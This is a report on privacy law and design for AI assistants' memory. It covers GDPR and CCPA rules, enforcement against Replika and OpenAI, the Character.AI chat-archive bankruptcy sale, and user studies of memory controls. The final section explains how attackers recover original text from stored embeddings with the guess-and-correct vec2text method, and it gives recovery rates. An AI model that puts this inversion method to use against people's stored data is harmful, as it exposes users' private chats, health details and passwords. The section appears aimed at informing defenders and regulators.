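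The harder case is a chat history from which someone could infer that the user has diabetes, though nobody has yet done so. On a broad reading of the judgments, it is already special-category data. Almost any long chat history would then qualify, since people reveal a good deal about their health and beliefs over two years of questions. On a narrower reading, the stricter rules apply once someone draws the inference or uses the data in a way that depends on it. The Court's language favours the broad reading, but the Court has not ruled on a chat history.

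### Facts about other people

Suppose Ana writes, "My sister Clara starts chemotherapy in Grenoble on Monday. Find me a hotel near the hospital." Clara is identifiable from her name and Ana's account, so the message contains Clara's personal data, some of it about her health. Ana can't consent on Clara's behalf. The GDPR's exemption for what people do in their private lives covers Ana when she types the message, but not the company that stores it.

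A provider could try to rely on legitimate interests to save the fact that Clara lives in Grenoble. One factor in the EDPB's balancing test is whether the person has any link to the company, and Clara may never have heard of the assistant. It is hard to find any exception that would cover saving the detail about chemotherapy. A cautious provider would use that detail to find the hotel and save nothing about the chemotherapy.

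Companies that get personal data from someone else must normally inform the person within a month. They can skip this if it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and a provider with no address for Clara would probably rely on this exception. Clara has the same rights as any user to get a copy of her data and have it erased. But to use them, she would have to guess that her sister had mentioned her, and the provider would have to search Ana's account and decide how much of Ana's private conversation to disclose.

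### Training and advertising as new purposes

A provider that collected chats to answer questions can reuse them for another purpose only if it shows that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or finds a separate legal ground for it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which the provider collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. If the original ground was consent, the provider generally has to ask again.

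Providers most often want to reuse memories to train the next model. The Board accepts that legitimate interests can be a legal ground for developing a model, subject to the same three steps. The provider would have to tell Ana and let her object. Legitimate interests don't lift the prohibition on using health data, which still covers her insulin. Removing her name from the training text would not solve this if the school, the town and the class trip still identified her.

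The EDPB also considered models that a company has trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model and the same company keeps using it, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should first check where the training data came from. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make that use unlawful. This gives developers a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous.

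Advertising is harder to justify without consent. In the Meta case, the Court found that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect the company to personalise adverts with their data unless they had agreed, so it could not rely on legitimate interests. People also have an absolute right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing. Showing Ana adverts for cool bags because she takes insulin would require her explicit consent. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and bars online platforms from targeting adverts using special-category data at all, but whether a chatbot counts as an online platform under that law is unsettled.

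### Access and erasure

Ana can ask any provider for a copy of all the personal data it holds about her, along with details of what the data is used for, who receives it and how long the provider plans to keep it. The first copy is free, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The provider has one month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complex.

The right of access covers summaries and inferences as well as what Ana typed, so she could request ChatGPT's memory summary even if the export file omits it. An access request might also settle whether Jarin and colleagues' "internal memory" is a hidden store, which the provider would have to disclose, or leftover passages, which it could explain were awaiting deletion. A separate right to take data elsewhere covers only what the user provided.

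Loomba and Leong connect mistaken memories to the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate and up to date, and to the right to have errors corrected. A user whose assistant wrongly records that their gluten allergy has gone can demand a correction. If the memory is a summary that software keeps rewriting, the provider also has to make sure the error doesn't return.

The right to erasure applies when the provider no longer needs the data, when the user withdraws consent and no other ground remains, when she successfully objects, or when the provider never had a right to the data. The provider must also tell anyone it passed the data to, unless that takes disproportionate effort. It may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. Ana would have a strong case for erasing the detail about her insulin, because she has withdrawn any consent she gave, and if she never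 gave explicit consent, storing the detail was probably unlawful.

### Whether a user embedding is personal data

All these rights depend on the information being personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition does not require the information to be readable, so a provider cannot exclude a user embedding just because it is a list of numbers. In a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The purpose of a user embedding is to make the model answer Ana differently from everybody else, so it relates to her even if no one can say what any one number means.

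The dispute is about whether the embedding can be linked to Ana. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, authorities should consider all the means that the provider or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify her, taking account of cost, time and available technology. The provider can easily identify her because it stores the embedding under her account so that it can load the right one when she logs in.

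Other holders are in a different position, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in a 2025 judgment about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that winds up failing banks. The SRB had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation, and it passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. The Court's press summary, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), reports three conclusions, which apply to embeddings roughly as follows.

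| What the Court held | What it suggests for Ana's embeddings |
|---|---|
| A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it | Embeddings of her messages, which include her views, relate to her |
| Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every holder | A company that receives her embedding without her name may not hold personal data, if it really can't identify her |
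| For the duty to inform people, what matters is whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at that moment | The provider must tell her about companies that will receive her embeddings, even if those companies can't identify her |

The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

The judgment gives some support to the view that embeddings cease to be personal data once they leave the provider. A firm that holds ten thousand unlabelled user embeddings, but has neither the list of names nor the model they belong to, can do little with them. Treating that firm as holding ten thousand profiles would impose duties it couldn't fulfil. For example, it couldn't answer an access request from Ana without first finding out which embedding was hers.

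The Court said only that pseudonymisation may prevent identification, depending on the circumstances. Researchers have recovered text from some embeddings and personal traits from others. If a recovered passage mentioned a Lyon school, a trip to Annecy and insulin, a colleague would recognise Ana without seeing her name. A company that holds another embedding made from Ana's writing could also compare the two, as with fingerprints. The law also takes account of technical progress, so an embedding that is anonymous to its holder today may not stay so.

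The Board's opinion also sets a demanding standard for calling a model trained on personal data anonymous. The chance of extracting a person's data directly and the chance of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant. The Board rules out calling a model anonymous if it is designed to reproduce information about a particular person, such as one trained on somebody's recordings to imitate their voice. An adapter trained to write like Ana looks very similar to such a model.

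User embeddings and adapters are probably always personal data for the provider that uses them. Anyone else who claims that they are anonymous should have to show it by testing whether the text or the person's traits can be recovered. So an erasure request from Ana must cover the embeddings too. If she requested access, a copy of several hundred numbers would be complete but useless to her. The GDPR requires information that people can understand, so the provider would probably need to explain what the numbers do.

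### The Digital Omnibus has not changed the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes a new wording under which information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. Rijo presents this as writing the SRB judgment into law. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed, arguing that the change departs from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The new wording could obscure the SRB judgment's point that the organisation collecting the data still has duties when the recipient can't identify anyone.

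The package has two parts, and headlines about its adoption refer to the law on AI. That law, in force since July 2026, mainly postpones parts of the EU's AI Act. The other part would amend the GDPR but is only a proposal, so as of early December 2026 the rules on consent, health data and erasure described above still apply.

On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It decided to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and to add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's report for the German site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The final negotiations can start only after that.

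The Commission also proposes to confirm that companies may develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests, and to tolerate leftover special-category data in training sets. It would also let companies refuse abusive access requests or charge for them, which could affect people who ask what an assistant has stored.

In *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb argues that the Council's version of the AI clause would presume in companies' favour whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including chats typed years ago. An assistant's memory would seem to be covered. In Rudl's less sweeping account, companies would still need a legitimate interest and people could still object, although he calls the legal footing shaky. noyb replies that restating the right to object protects nobody because the right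 already exists. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the value of objecting will depend on whether providers make it easy.

### Two Italian decisions

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against chatbot providers earlier than most regulators. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy because of risks to children. On 10 April 2025 it fined Replika's maker, the San Francisco company Luka, €5 million. The EDPB's notice, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, lists the GDPR articles at issue, including those on lawfulness, transparency and data protection by design.

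The Italian data protection authority's central finding was that Luka, the developer of Replika, had not identified a legal ground for its use of people's data before 2 February 2023. Its privacy policy mentioned contract, consent and legal authorisation without saying which applied to what, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Users therefore couldn't tell whether Luka was relying on their consent, which they could withdraw, or on a ground that didn't require it. The company also said that minors could not use Replika but had no age checks until that date. A summary on datepersonale.md, the site of Moldova's data protection authority, records that its later checks still had flaws. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) mentions a separate Italian investigation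 into how Luka trained its model.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The main grounds, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, were that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users about it. The order, dated 2 November, also faulted OpenAI for not reporting a March 2023 data breach and required a public information campaign.

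OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended it on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, took the annulment as a rejection of the authority's findings. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) appeared in June, after the court had published its reasons, and is more reliable. It explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

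Under the GDPR, one national authority leads on cases that affect several countries, normally the authority where the company has its main EU office. OpenAI's is in Ireland. PPC Land expects the ruling to influence how regulators across Europe handle such cases. The EDPB lists the Replika decision as a national case, and a company without an EU office has no single lead authority. A small developer without an EU office may therefore face any of the national regulators, while the largest providers depend mostly on the Irish regulator's decisions.

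Neither decision considered an assistant's saved memories in detail, but a provider that can't say which legal ground covers its memory feature would be repeating a mistake that Luka was fined for.

### California's rules

California's consumer privacy law (CCPA), by contrast, generally lets a business collect and keep personal information after giving notice, as long as its use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The consumer can then limit some uses.

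| Question | EU (GDPR) | California (CCPA) |
|---|---|---|
| May a provider save Ana's job? | Only with a legal ground | Yes, after notice |
| May it save her insulin? | Usually only with explicit consent | Yes, though she can limit some uses of sensitive information |
| Do inferences count? | Yes, if they relate to her | Yes, if the business uses them to build a profile |
| Can she correct an error? | Yes | Yes |
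| What can she have deleted? | Any personal data, if one of the legal reasons applies | Information collected from her, with exceptions |
| Do embeddings and models count? | Depends on whether the holder can identify her | The law names AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" |

The CCPA lets a consumer delete the information a business collected from her, but this right may not cover what an assistant inferred about her, even though she has a right to see it. A business needs permission in advance to sell information about children under 16, but it can sell an adult's information unless she opts out. Transferring customers' data in a merger or bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale, provided that the new owner uses the data consistently with the law.

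### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

That exception became important in October 2026, when Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Users often talk to the same characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). It planned to auction this archive, along with other assets, on 1 December.

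The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the plan. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objection from a release by California's attorney general. The sale would have covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It would have included chat histories linked to each user's profile, IP addresses, and risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The release also quotes the company's statement in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

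Buyers were hard to assess. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only disclosed bidder had been set up a day before it was selected. Maryland's attorney general, quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026), urged the court to change the terms of the auction.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibited the transfer of personal information may sell that information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or after a hearing at which the court approves the sale. An independent privacy ombudsman advises the court in such cases. Many companies also reserve the right, elsewhere in the same policy, to transfer data if the business changes hands. This would surprise users who read only the promise not to sell, and a court has to decide how far that promise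 binds the company.

Excluding under-18s' accounts from the sale would meet part of the objection, but it would protect only minors whom the company can recognise. A fourteen-year-old who signed up with a false birth date may look like an adult in the records. On the figures in the objection, roughly 19 million other US accounts would still be for sale.

If Ana had used Character.AI in Lyon, a buyer that took over her chats would become responsible for her data under the GDPR and would need its own legal ground to keep it. The buyer would have to tell her who it was, normally within a month. Her consent would be a weak basis for the transfer because she gave it to a different company. Any health details in her chats would need explicit consent that named the buyer. Paying for the chats would not by itself allow the buyer to use them as training data or to build advertising profiles.

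## What users understand, and designs that ask before saving

A provider that relies on consent needs users who know what they are agreeing to, and interviews suggest that many don't. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, how they thought an assistant's memory worked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the method that searches stored memories.) Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation. Others believed that the company trained its model on their chats, so their details might appear in a stranger's chat. The more technically minded participants described software that picks out facts and stores them separately, which is roughly right. Many said they had no clear idea, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

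If Ana thinks closing the window clears everything, she has no reason to avoid mentioning her insulin, but if she thinks every message trains the model, she may keep useful details to herself. The researchers expected misunderstandings like these to affect what people disclose, but they did not observe anyone's chats. Several participants listed ChatGPT 3.5 or other assistants among their tools, so the belief that memory ends with the conversation may have been accurate for what they used.

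In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people recruited on a Chinese campus in the year ChatGPT's memory launched. Only five understood long-term memory, and 30 were unaware of any notice when the assistant saved something to it.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets* (also listed as *Relational Gains, Privacy Strains*). Most reacted badly when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. They described its memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's, unable to forget, and without emotion, though they also thought that being remembered helps to build a relationship. Their surprise could count against a provider that relies on legitimate interests.

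### Which uses people accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested what makes it more acceptable to share users' chats. They showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each, in which someone had received their conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details remained. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

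Only the last three details reliably affected ratings of appropriateness, which fell by 4.2 points if nobody had told the user, by 2.0 if identifying details remained and by 1.4 if the chats were not anonymous. The statistical model's estimate for a typical scenario is about 41 with all three safeguards and about 34 with none. The safeguards reduced disapproval a little, but people still disapproved.

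The results also offer little support for asking users for consent rather than just informing them. Participants who read that the company had informed them gave ratings only 0.4 points lower than those who read that it had asked for consent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wording may explain this, because the scenario said that the company asked but not that the user agreed.

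Participants rated sharing with a hospital about the same as sharing with an insurance company, although contextual integrity would predict a clear difference. They may object to any outside recipient, or they may have stopped noticing details by the twentieth scenario.

People are more relaxed about chatbots remembering their chats than about chatbots passing them on. Participants' average willingness to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers was 62.9, compared with 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for email. A premium subscription worth $200 a month did not raise any of the last three to neutral. Other people want an assistant to know more about them. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 people with moderate to high loneliness built their own support chatbots and used them for about a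 week. They asked for adjustable memory, but also for an assistant that would learn about them from their online activity and surroundings.

### Why people disclose so much

People can confide in an assistant even when they know it is a machine. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 US users who had felt some empathy from a chatbot. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, so it should not have attracted mainly people worried about it. Participants described empathy as understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most said that an AI could not share their feelings or care about them, but its understanding and helpfulness still led them to reveal more than they otherwise would have. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little to reduce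 what they disclose.

Memory can increase disclosure further. Companion app users interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) described sharing more over time, partly because the companion remembered earlier conversations. One was more careful with ChatGPT, which they regarded as a "very intelligent box". Zaman and Hoque also attribute the health details in the chats donated to their study to conversational warmth, but chat logs cannot show why people shared those details.

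### What people do

Much of the evidence on behaviour is still self-reported. In Tran and colleagues' study, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% said they had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Their worry may still be sincere, because a useful answer can depend on sensitive details. Ana, for example, has to mention insulin to get a packing list that allows for it.

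Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Of those asked about each control, 46% reported deleting conversations, 14% opting out of model training, and 4% using on-device processing. Some misunderstood on-device processing, and one thought it was a way to continue a chat on another device. About one in six participants had concluded that no control offers real protection.

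In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 US participants a chatbot with ordinary memory settings and a made-up message based on a disclosure each had regretted. They asked participants to assume they did not want the message kept, then watched them try to remove it. Only three found the memory settings. Seven told the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, tested it, and did not believe its denial because the number was still visible in the chat. All the participants had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they had more reason than most people to know where the settings were.

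### Six ways to ask

Designers can choose when the software asks users whether to save a detail. What happens to a detail such as Ana's insulin depends on the design, especially on what the software does when she ignores the question.

| Design | User agrees to keep it | User refuses | User does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default | May enter memory once it is on | Stays in the chat only | Stays in the chat only |
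| Prompt before each save | Enters memory, with any edits | Stays in the chat only | Waits for approval |
| Permission by category | Enters memory, as do similar details | Stays in the chat only | Depends on the default for that category |
| Expiry date | Enters memory, and the chat stays | Chat disappears on the set date | Chat disappears on the set date |
| Temporary chat | User stays in an ordinary chat, and it may enter memory | User opens a temporary chat, and it stays out of memory | May enter memory |
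| Warning on sending | Message goes out unchanged | Message goes out with the detail replaced | Message stays unsent |

"Stays in the chat only" is weaker protection than it sounds. TechRepublic points out that Claude, for example, has a separate setting that lets it search past conversations. Claude could still retrieve a detail this way even if it had not saved it.

**Memory off by default.** Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose that each new conversation start without any memory. The user would then give permission by purpose, choosing a workspace such as "school" or "home", and the assistant would use and add to that workspace alone. Ana could keep information about her insulin in "home" and write to her head teacher from "school", where the assistant couldn't use it. The researchers based the proposal on interviews and did not build it. Claude already lets users turn memory off for a single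 new chat, but according to Anthropic, they can't change that setting once a task has started.

Kwesi and colleagues asked each participant to rate four of nine controls by how much each would change their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional conversations. The odds of a higher rating were 60% lower for a switch that turns memory on or off than for a button that deletes a conversation. This compares the switch with the most familiar control, the delete button, so it does not mean that the switch made people less willing to use a chatbot. Some participants saw a dilemma, since a chatbot that forgets everything protects their privacy but never gets to know them.

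**A prompt before each save.** ChatGPT tells users about a new memory only after saving it. In a screenshot published by Dash and colleagues, a user mentions preferring work-life balance, and ChatGPT reports that it has updated its memory. Several of Zhang, Ma and colleagues' interviewees wanted to approve entries before they were saved. The researchers suggest holding each new entry as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. The assistant would also ask before replacing an old fact or recording a guess about the user. Claude has moved in the opposite direction by saving memories during the conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that this removes the pause at the end in which a user might have decided against keeping something.

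The closest design to asking before saving that researchers have tested is MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, though it does not block saves. After each exchange, it lists private facts that a model could infer from the user's past messages. Red marks the most sensitive ones, and opacity shows the confidence of the inference. Clicking on one shows the words behind it, which the user can change. In a five-day lab test with 36 people, it improved privacy awareness and protection over both ChatGPT's own controls and manual editing, without noticeably slowing people down.

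According to Anthropic, the first time Claude declines to save something on a sensitive topic, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on a setting allowing such topics. The notice appears only once. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that people on older versions or the mobile app do not see it, and Claude leaves the detail out of memory. Turning the setting on does not make Claude save details from earlier conversations. Claude therefore treats a lack of response as a refusal, which is the safer reading. But one setting covers all the sensitive topics. Anthropic gives the example of Claude remembering a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, and a user who wants that must also let Claude remember their politics.

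Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about 179 occasions when they had wanted an assistant to forget something, and sorted the answers into 15 categories. Some match the law's special categories, but others do not, such as negative self-image, conflicts with friends and looking for a new job while still employed. Their prototype, FENCE, protects all 15 by default, and users can untick any of them. A small model on the user's computer reads each message, and if it finds a protected category, it keeps the whole conversation out of memory. A banner names the category and lets the user override the decision.

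FENCE also deletes a protected conversation after 24 hours unless the user extends the limit to three days or a week, or keeps the chat but excludes it from memory. Under the default settings, Ana's message about Annecy would count as health information, so her packing list and the mention of insulin would be deleted a day later. To keep the list for a three-day trip, she would need to notice the countdown in time to extend it or keep the chat.

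The 15 participants each tried FENCE and the ordinary settings. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember and why, and ten trusted it more. They rated FENCE as slightly less mentally demanding, but the difference could be chance. Xu and colleagues also conclude that people did not lose useful features under stronger protection. A one-hour session is too short to show that, because the loss comes months later, when the assistant lacks a fact that would have helped.

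FENCE's detector also makes mistakes. On 1,300 test messages, the small model found 82% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it gave were right. Google's larger Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and 66% of its labels were right. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the labels in everyday use, because more than three quarters of the test messages were sensitive by design. One participant also objected that a chat can run for years, and a single sensitive remark would keep all of it out of memory. FENCE sends every message to Gemini for an answer, so it controls only its own memory, not any copies Google may hold.

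ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats, which Claude calls incognito chats. Users open one before they start typing, and nothing in it enters memory, though Claude still keeps a copy for 30 days by default. Kwesi and colleagues' participants were about as willing to use a chatbot with anonymous chats as one that let them delete conversations. Some liked the idea of venting without seeing their words again, and one wanted to avoid a "cringe archive".

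Users have to realise in advance that they need a private window, though. People in Xu and colleagues' survey had disclosed things while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Ana would be unlikely to think of opening a private window to ask about a school trip.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) adds a privacy panel to a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When the user presses send, software checks the message for names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and dates of birth. If it finds any, the panel opens beside the chat. The user can replace each item with a label such as "[Phone number]", something vaguer or a fake, and can undo the change. The panel also has short answers to questions about privacy, shortcuts for turning off memory and model training,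 and a button that sends the message.

Ten computer science students did realistic tasks such as summarising documents and drafting emails, first without the panel and then with it. They did not know the study was about privacy. They answered the same questions about sensitive information at least a week before and a week after. With so few students and no group that went without the panel, the study can suggest which features help but not how much. The panel would also miss Ana's insulin, because her message contains none of the six kinds of detail. "Memory" in this copy meant only the last seven messages, so the students were not deciding about a lasting record.

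### Repeated requests and unforeseen uses

People who face too many questions may stop reading them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues concede that more control takes more mental effort, and that the resulting fatigue can make users feel less in control. Zhang, Ye and colleagues cite a finding that 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy in 2002, and about 1% after a public row over privacy. A yes-or-no prompt is much easier to read than a policy, but people can dismiss it just as quickly. Even small obstacles matter in emotional conversations. Kwesi and colleagues' participants thought an extra login step would protect them as well as deletion would, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot.

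Asking users before saving each memory may be less of a burden than critics fear. The entries that Dash and colleagues found average about 32 per person over at least three months of use. One question per entry seems bearable, although heavy users would face many more. This approach is harder to apply to the continually updated summary that OpenAI now uses, because there is no single moment at which to ask.

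To reduce fatigue, Xu and colleagues propose a standing rule that the user sets once. They argue that the software should lean towards forgetting, because a user can easily restore a useful fact but may not be able to undo an unwanted memory. Eleven of their 15 participants changed the default categories, so most made a deliberate choice, at least while a researcher was watching.

Users who set a standing rule still can't foresee how their information will be used. When Ana agrees in May, she can't know what the assistant will do with the fact in August, which harmless details it might combine, or how the product will change. Since August 2026, for example, what Claude remembers from chats has also been available in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for carrying out longer tasks. Someone who was happy for Claude to remember a remark in conversation now has an assistant that can draw on it while preparing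 documents.

Expiry dates limit how long a fact remains available for uses that nobody foresaw. An assistant could also ask again before using a sensitive fact, such as when it is about to mention Ana's insulin in a letter. By then she would know the recipient and the purpose, but she would have one more question to answer. Xu and colleagues would put more of the burden on providers by having them announce any change in what memory can hold and apply the user's rules to connected apps as well as chats. Otherwise, even if Ana never mentioned her insulin in a conversation, the assistant could learn about it from a pharmacy's email.

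## Recovering text from stored embeddings

An index of past chats stores an embedding of each passage as well as its text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered many short texts word for word from the embeddings of commercial models, although developers often assume that embeddings keep a text's meaning but lose its wording.

The index also contains the chats themselves, so embedding inversion matters mainly when the embeddings leave the provider or are kept after the text is deleted. A provider might send only embeddings to another company whose search service it rents. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether such a company could rebuild the text. The provider might also delete Ana's message about Annecy but overlook its embedding in a backup. Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations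 that keep only embeddings, to hold less personal data, may still hold recoverable text.

### The problem an attacker has to solve

If f is the embedding model and x is Ana's message, the index contains e = f(x). The attacker has e and wants x. Morris and colleagues write this as a search for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

x̂ = argmax cos(f(x), e), over all possible texts x

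An embedding model cannot be run backwards, because it compresses text of any length into a fixed quantity of numbers (1,536 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small). Trying every text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^143 different texts of 32 tokens. But an attacker can easily check a single guess by embedding it with the same model and computing its cosine similarity to the stored embedding. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share an embedding in practice, so a similarity of 1 almost certainly means that the guess is the original text.

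The attacker usually has to know which embedding model the provider uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) identifies the model behind a search system using only its results, which it compares with those of a list of candidate models. The method needs a public document collection, and Ana's chats are not public. Still, only a few companies sell widely used embedding models, so the list of candidates is short.

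### Guessing and correcting

Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, uses two language models, a guesser and a corrector. To train them, the attacker embeds millions of public texts with the provider's embedding model. The guesser learns from these pairs of texts and embeddings to reconstruct a text from its embedding. It usually gets the topic and many of the words right, but almost never the whole text.

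The attacker then embeds the guess. The corrector takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the text of the guess, and writes a new version. The attacker embeds that version and repeats the cycle until the similarity between the two embeddings stops rising.

Suppose Ana had written, "My class is going to Annecy and I must keep my insulin cool." Embeddings with three invented numbers each are enough to illustrate one round of text recovery.

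| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's sentence (the target) | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 1 |
| Guess: "My family is going to Annecy and I must keep my lunch cool." | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.864 |
| Correction: "My class is going to Annecy and I must keep my medicine cool." | (0.64, 0.60, 0.48) | 0.998 |

Subtracting the guess's embedding from the target gives (−0.20, 0.04, 0.48). The corrector was trained on many such differences, paired with the wording changes that removed them, and here it replaces "family" and "lunch". The remaining difference is (−0.04, 0.04, 0.00), and another round might change "medicine" to "insulin". In a real model no single number represents medicine, so the corrector has to learn from patterns across the whole embedding.

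Morris and colleagues recover a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass from its embedding. The first guess got his name right but his birthday, birth year and home town wrong, and its similarity to the original was 0.85. By the third round only a comma was missing, and the fourth round restored it.

Embedding each new guess is essential to the method. In one comparison, vec2text recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, but a version that could not embed its guesses recovered 4.2%.

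### How much text comes back

The often-cited 92% exact recovery rate that Morris and colleagues reported comes from their best setting. The attack kept several candidate texts at each of 50 rounds, and the texts to be recovered were 32 tokens long and came from the same source as the training texts.

| Embedding model | Texts | Effort | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | Guess only | 0% |
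| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, one candidate | 40.6% |
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 8.0% |

Ana's original question about packing for Annecy is roughly 30 tokens long, within the range where the attack works best. If the assistant embeds longer passages, such as several messages at once, exact recovery becomes unlikely. But someone could learn about her health without recovering every word. For 81-token passages, the recovered texts still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals.

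Clinical notes were a harder test because the guesser and corrector were trained on Wikipedia. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' identities with invented names, and cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. It did best with general medical words such as "transferred" and worst with specific descriptions such as "hypoxic". In one published example it turned the surname Arntson into Arpson, which might still be enough for someone who knew the patient to recognise them.

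Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the work with the models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia texts and 8.1% of the 81-token passages, close to the original results. They could not confirm the 60.9% figure because Morris and colleagues did not release the model they trained for 32-token passages. The released model, meant for texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of those passages. An attacker therefore needs training texts that match the length of the target text, or loses most of the accuracy.

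The reproduction also found weaker results on several unfamiliar kinds of text. For a set of biomedical articles, the BLEU score, which measures matching sequences of words on a scale of 0 to 100, was 8.6, compared with the 22.8 that Morris and colleagues reported. Some of the original tests used as few as 90 texts, which may explain part of the difference.

Seputis and Langerak also tested the attacks on passwords from a 2015 leak. The attack on OpenAI's model recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "josue12", and 4% of the hard ones, while the attack on GTR-base recovered none. They embedded each password alone, so the results do not show how often an attacker could recover one from the middle of a chat message.

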